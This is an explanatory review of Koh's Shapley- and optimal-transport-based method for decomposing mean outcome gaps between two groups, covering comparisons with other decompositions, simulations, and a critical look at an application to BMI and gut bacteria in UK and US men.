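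| Covariate | Shapley value | Equal surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 41 |
| Years of education | 3 | −8 |
| Weekly hours | 14 | 11 |
| Marital status | −15 | −20 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The equal surplus value gives each covariate what it contributes alone, plus an equal share of whatever remains. It has every property in the list above except the one about players who never make a difference. If the earnings example had a third, irrelevant covariate, the equal surplus value would assign it a third of the interaction, or 0.67. In the table, this one property nearly halves the contribution of age.

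Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also provide a significance test for each contribution. With the Shapley value, every covariate except education contributes significantly. But their method does not split the gap into explained and unexplained parts. It adds covariates to a classifier used for both groups, and never gives women the covariates of men. It therefore cannot show whether age matters because men and women differ in age or because age relates to income differently in the two groups.

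### One switch for the model and one for each covariate

Koh changes H's mean outcome into K's with a series of switches. One switch replaces f_H with f_K, and each of the others replaces one covariate's values in H with those in K. The mean is E_H[f_H(X)] with all the switches off and E_K[f_K(X)] with all of them on. In the cooperative game, the switches are the players, and the gap is the payoff divided among them.

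Averaging over every order of the switches, as the ordinary Shapley value does, makes the unexplained part depend on the number of covariates. Koh gives an example in which x1 and x2 are 0 for everyone in H and 1 for everyone in K, f_H is always 0, and f_K = x1 × x2. The gap is 1 and appears only when all three switches are on. The Shapley value gives each switch a third of the gap, so the unexplained part is 1/3. If f_K were the product of ten such covariates, the unexplained part would be 1/11.

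Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value avoids this by grouping players into unions and considering only orders that keep each union together. Koh puts the model switch in one union and all the covariate switches in the other. The model therefore switches either before or after all the covariates, and the unexplained part in the example is ½ regardless of the number of covariates.

The calculation has two stages. The first divides the gap between the two unions. With d(x) = f_K(x) − f_H(x), and with f̄(x) for the average of f_H(x) and f_K(x), the result is:

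Unexplained = ½ E_H[d(X)] + ½ E_K[d(X)]

Explained = E_K[f̄(X)] − E_H[f̄(X)]

Each part is the simple average of its values under the two reference groups, as in Kitagawa's formulas. The second stage divides the explained part among the covariates by applying the Shapley formula to the mean of f̄ as covariates switch from H to K.

For linear models, the result is the KOB decomposition that uses the average of the two groups' slopes. If f̄ is additive but non-linear, each covariate contributes the difference between the two groups' averages of its curve, regardless of the order. In the example where union members earn 10 more than other workers and industry has no effect, Koh's method always assigns the whole gap of −0.9 to membership, whereas the 2025 method of Quintero and colleagues could assign it to either membership or industry, depending on the order.

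The method also passes the shared-f test, because if f_H and f_K are the same, d is zero everywhere and so is the unexplained part. Since the model has only one switch, the method never divides the unexplained part among covariates, and the zero-point problem does not arise. An analyst therefore cannot use it to find out, for example, whether men and women get different returns on schooling.

### People who combine the covariates of two groups

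Partway through the switching, some covariates come from K and others from H. The data for the two groups do not determine the mean outcome at that point, because they contain no pairing between members of K and members of H.

Suppose that each person in groups H and K tosses a fair coin and records the result twice, as x1 and x2, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The groups then have identical distributions, and the outcome, x1 × x2, has a mean of ½ in both. If we take x1 from K and x2 from H, the mean depends on how we pair people across the groups, even though the data are the same. It remains ½ if we pair people with the same result, falls to ¼ if we pair them at random, because the two values are then independent, and falls to 0 if we pair people with opposite results.

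In this example, each covariate's final contribution is zero even with random pairing, because the fall to ¼ in one order cancels the rise from ¼ in the other. When the groups differ, the errors need not cancel. Suppose a bonus goes only to workers with both a degree and a licence. Half of H have both and half have neither. In K, everyone has a licence and half also have a degree. Half of each group receive the bonus, so there is no gap.

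| Covariates taken from K | Share with bonus, random pairing | Share with bonus, closest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Degree only | 25% | 50% |
| Licence only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **Contribution of degree** | **−12.5 points** | **0** |
| **Contribution of licence** | **+12.5 points** | **0** |

With random pairing, the degree appears to lower K's bonus rate, although degrees are equally common in both groups. The adapted version of SHAP would give the same figures. Closest pairing matches graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates, so the only change is that non-graduates gain a licence, which doesn't earn them a bonus.

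Koh finds the closest pairing by solving an optimal-transport problem. Problems of this kind ask how to move goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of pairing a member of K with a member of H is

Σ (x_Kj − x_Hj)² / s_j²,

where x_Kj and x_Hj are their values of covariate j, and s_j² is the average of that covariate's variances in the two groups. Dividing by s_j² prevents a change of units, such as from years to months, from affecting the result. The best pairing has the lowest average cost, and every person must count equally within their own group. If the groups are the same size, each person usually has one partner. If they are not, some people share their weight among several partners. Covariates that do not vary within either group play no part in the cost.

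Koh requires a pairing rule to meet three conditions:

- If the groups have identical distributions, everyone's partner has the same covariates as they do.
- Exchanging the names of the groups leaves the pairs the same.
- Listing the covariates in a different order also leaves the pairs the same.

Random pairing fails the first condition, as the coin example shows. A common approximation to optimal transport, which spreads each person's weight a little over everyone in the other group, also fails it. The closest pairing meets all three conditions, but they do not determine it uniquely. A pairing that minimizes absolute instead of squared differences could also meet them, and might match different people and therefore give different contributions.

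Fairlie's method for logit models also requires a choice of how to pair people, and it pairs them by the rank of their predicted probability. Koh's pairs depend only on the covariates, so they stay the same if the analyst changes the prediction model. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues avoid pairing by switching a covariate's distribution, given the covariates that influence it, from one group's to the other's. This requires the analyst to know which covariates influence which.

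Unlike Rothe's method, Koh's also has no separate term for a difference in how strongly covariates are related. In the example where hours and pay have a correlation of 0.5 in K but are independent in H, Rothe's method attributes 0.5 of the 5.5 gap to dependence. If the covariates are normally distributed, Koh's method attributes 2.25 to hours and 3.25 to pay, and each number includes half of the dependence effect.

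Even the closest pairing can require predictions for implausible people. If a worker aged 33 with 8 years of experience is paired with one aged 50 with 25, the calculation might require the predicted pay of a 33-year-old with 25 years of experience. Close pairing makes such combinations rarer, but if, for example, only K treats burn victims, they must be paired with other kinds of patients in H.

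### Simulations

Koh tested the method on simulated groups with 5 to 20 covariates. He trained the prediction models on 1,000 people per group and computed the decomposition on another 100 or 200. The true functions were linear in some simulations, and in others they were curved, had interactions, or both. Koh compared linear regression with two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks, and repeated each setting 100 times.

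When the true functions were linear, linear regression was nearly as accurate as a calculation with the true functions themselves. The machine-learning models had larger errors, even with 1,000 people per group, and these errors tended to increase with the number of covariates. When the true functions had curves or interactions, linear regression had large errors and the machine-learning models were much more accurate.

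An exact calculation needs the mean outcome for every combination of switched covariates, and 20 covariates have over a million combinations. Koh's shortcut averages over a random sample of orders. Within each order, the contributions add up to the explained part, so their averages do too. With 1,000 random orders, the results had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the exact ones.

Another set of simulations compared pairing rules by using the same people as both groups. The closest pairing matched everyone with themselves, so the mean outcome did not change as covariates switched. With random pairing, the mean typically changed by 0.2 to 0.3. With 15 covariates and 200 people per group, dividing the explained part took 2.9 seconds with the closest pairing and about 470 seconds with random pairing. The closest pairing was faster because it uses 200 pairs, while random pairing in Koh's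 version uses all 40,000 possible pairs.

These tests provide little evidence about whether closest pairing gives better contributions when groups differ. In the simulations with different groups, Koh used closest pairing to calculate the correct answers, so these simulations show only that the method can recover the contributions defined by that pairing. The direct comparison of pairing rules used identical groups, for which every covariate's contribution is zero under all the rules Koh tried. This was also an easy case for closest pairing because each person had an exact copy in the other group. In real data, the groups consist of different people, and with dozens of covariates even a person's closest match can be quite different from them.

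### Body mass and gut bacteria in two countries

Koh applied the method to men aged 30 to 70 in the American Gut Project, which collects stool samples from volunteers. Group K is 730 men in the United Kingdom, and group H is 1,864 men in the United States. The outcome is body mass index (BMI), and the covariates are the relative amounts of 53 genera of gut bacteria. Mean BMI was 24.91 in the United Kingdom and 25.44 in the United States. The gap between the model's average predictions was −0.528, which the method divides as follows:

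| Part | Contribution to the gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | −0.428 | 81% |
| Explained | −0.100 | 19% |

The explained part is the sum of many small contributions that largely cancel. The positive ones add up to about 0.175 and the negative ones to about −0.275. The largest in absolute value are those of *Corynebacterium*, at 0.077, and *Finegoldia*, at −0.065. As a percentage of the explained part, *Corynebacterium* would account for −77%, an example of the problem with shares that Audoly and colleagues warn about.

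Koh highlights two genera that earlier research has linked to obesity. *Bifidobacterium*, which studies have found to be less common in obese people, was slightly rarer in the British samples and contributes 0.044. *Akkermansia*, which counteracted diet-induced obesity in experiments, was more common there and contributes −0.021. Koh suggests that both may be worth investigating as treatment targets, but stresses that the contributions are descriptive, not causal.

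The evidence for this is weak, because the bacteria hardly predict BMI. Koh tested five models on men they had not been trained on and chose the most accurate. This was LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, with a typical error of 4.161 BMI units, barely better than the 4.179 of linear regression. Koh's significance test for the gap implies that the standard deviation of BMI is about 4.1, if it is similar in both countries. Predicting his country's average for every man would then have been about as accurate as any of the models.

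This also affects how to read the 81%. Koh attributes much of the gap to differences in how gut bacteria relate to BMI, but notes that the unexplained part also includes the effects of age, diet, physical activity and anything else missing from the covariates. Since the bacteria predict BMI so poorly in both countries, these missing factors are more likely to account for most of the unexplained part.

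The application hardly tests how the method treats interactions, either. The selected LightGBM model is a sum of trees that split only once, so it is additive. With an additive model, neither the order nor the pairing affects the contributions. They matter here only because Koh adjusts for relative amounts. Each man's 53 values are logarithms that must add up to zero, and a mixture of two men's values usually does not, so Koh subtracts the mixture's average from every value before predicting. The calculation took 18 minutes and 646 random orders, mostly because of this adjustment.

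Koh's standard errors for the genera's contributions reflect only the random choice of orderings. The largest is 0.00011, which makes the contributions look far more precise than they are. Koh leaves to future work the standard errors that would show how much the contributions might change with a different sample of men or newly fitted models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether any genus's contribution differs from zero. The method also averages the models' predictions without the correction that double machine learning makes for regularisation.

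### The dispute over averaging references

Quintero and colleagues object to averaging over the two reference groups because a small positive average can come from either two small positive values or two large values with opposite signs.

In the previous section's example with large flips, the unexplained part was +10 when H was the reference and −10 when K was. Koh's method would report the unexplained part as 0 and attribute the whole gap of 1 to the covariates.

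The case for averaging is that analysts often have no good reason to favour either group. Quintero and colleagues see no more natural direction in their hospital example and acknowledge that some researchers might pick whichever reference suits them. Koh's method removes that choice, because exchanging the groups only reverses the sign of every contribution. The averaged unexplained part is also easy to interpret as the mean difference between f_K and f_H in a population with equal numbers from each group. In the example, it is zero because the difference is +10 for one half and −10 for the other.

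A mean of zero correctly describes that population, but it hides what a decision-maker would most need to know. The equal weights are also a choice. The British sample is less than half the size of the American one, and weighting each country by its number of men would give a different split unless the average of d were the same in both. Averaging also requires overlap in both directions, so a profile found in only one group is a problem.

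Analysts can report the average together with the two results behind it, both for each covariate and for the totals, because Koh's method already evaluates f_H and f_K separately to get f̄. For the British and American men, Koh reports only the averages. An explained part of −0.10 could come from −0.15 with one reference and −0.05 with the other, in which case gut bacteria would slightly widen the gap under both. It could also come from −0.60 and +0.40, in which case the two references would give opposite signs.
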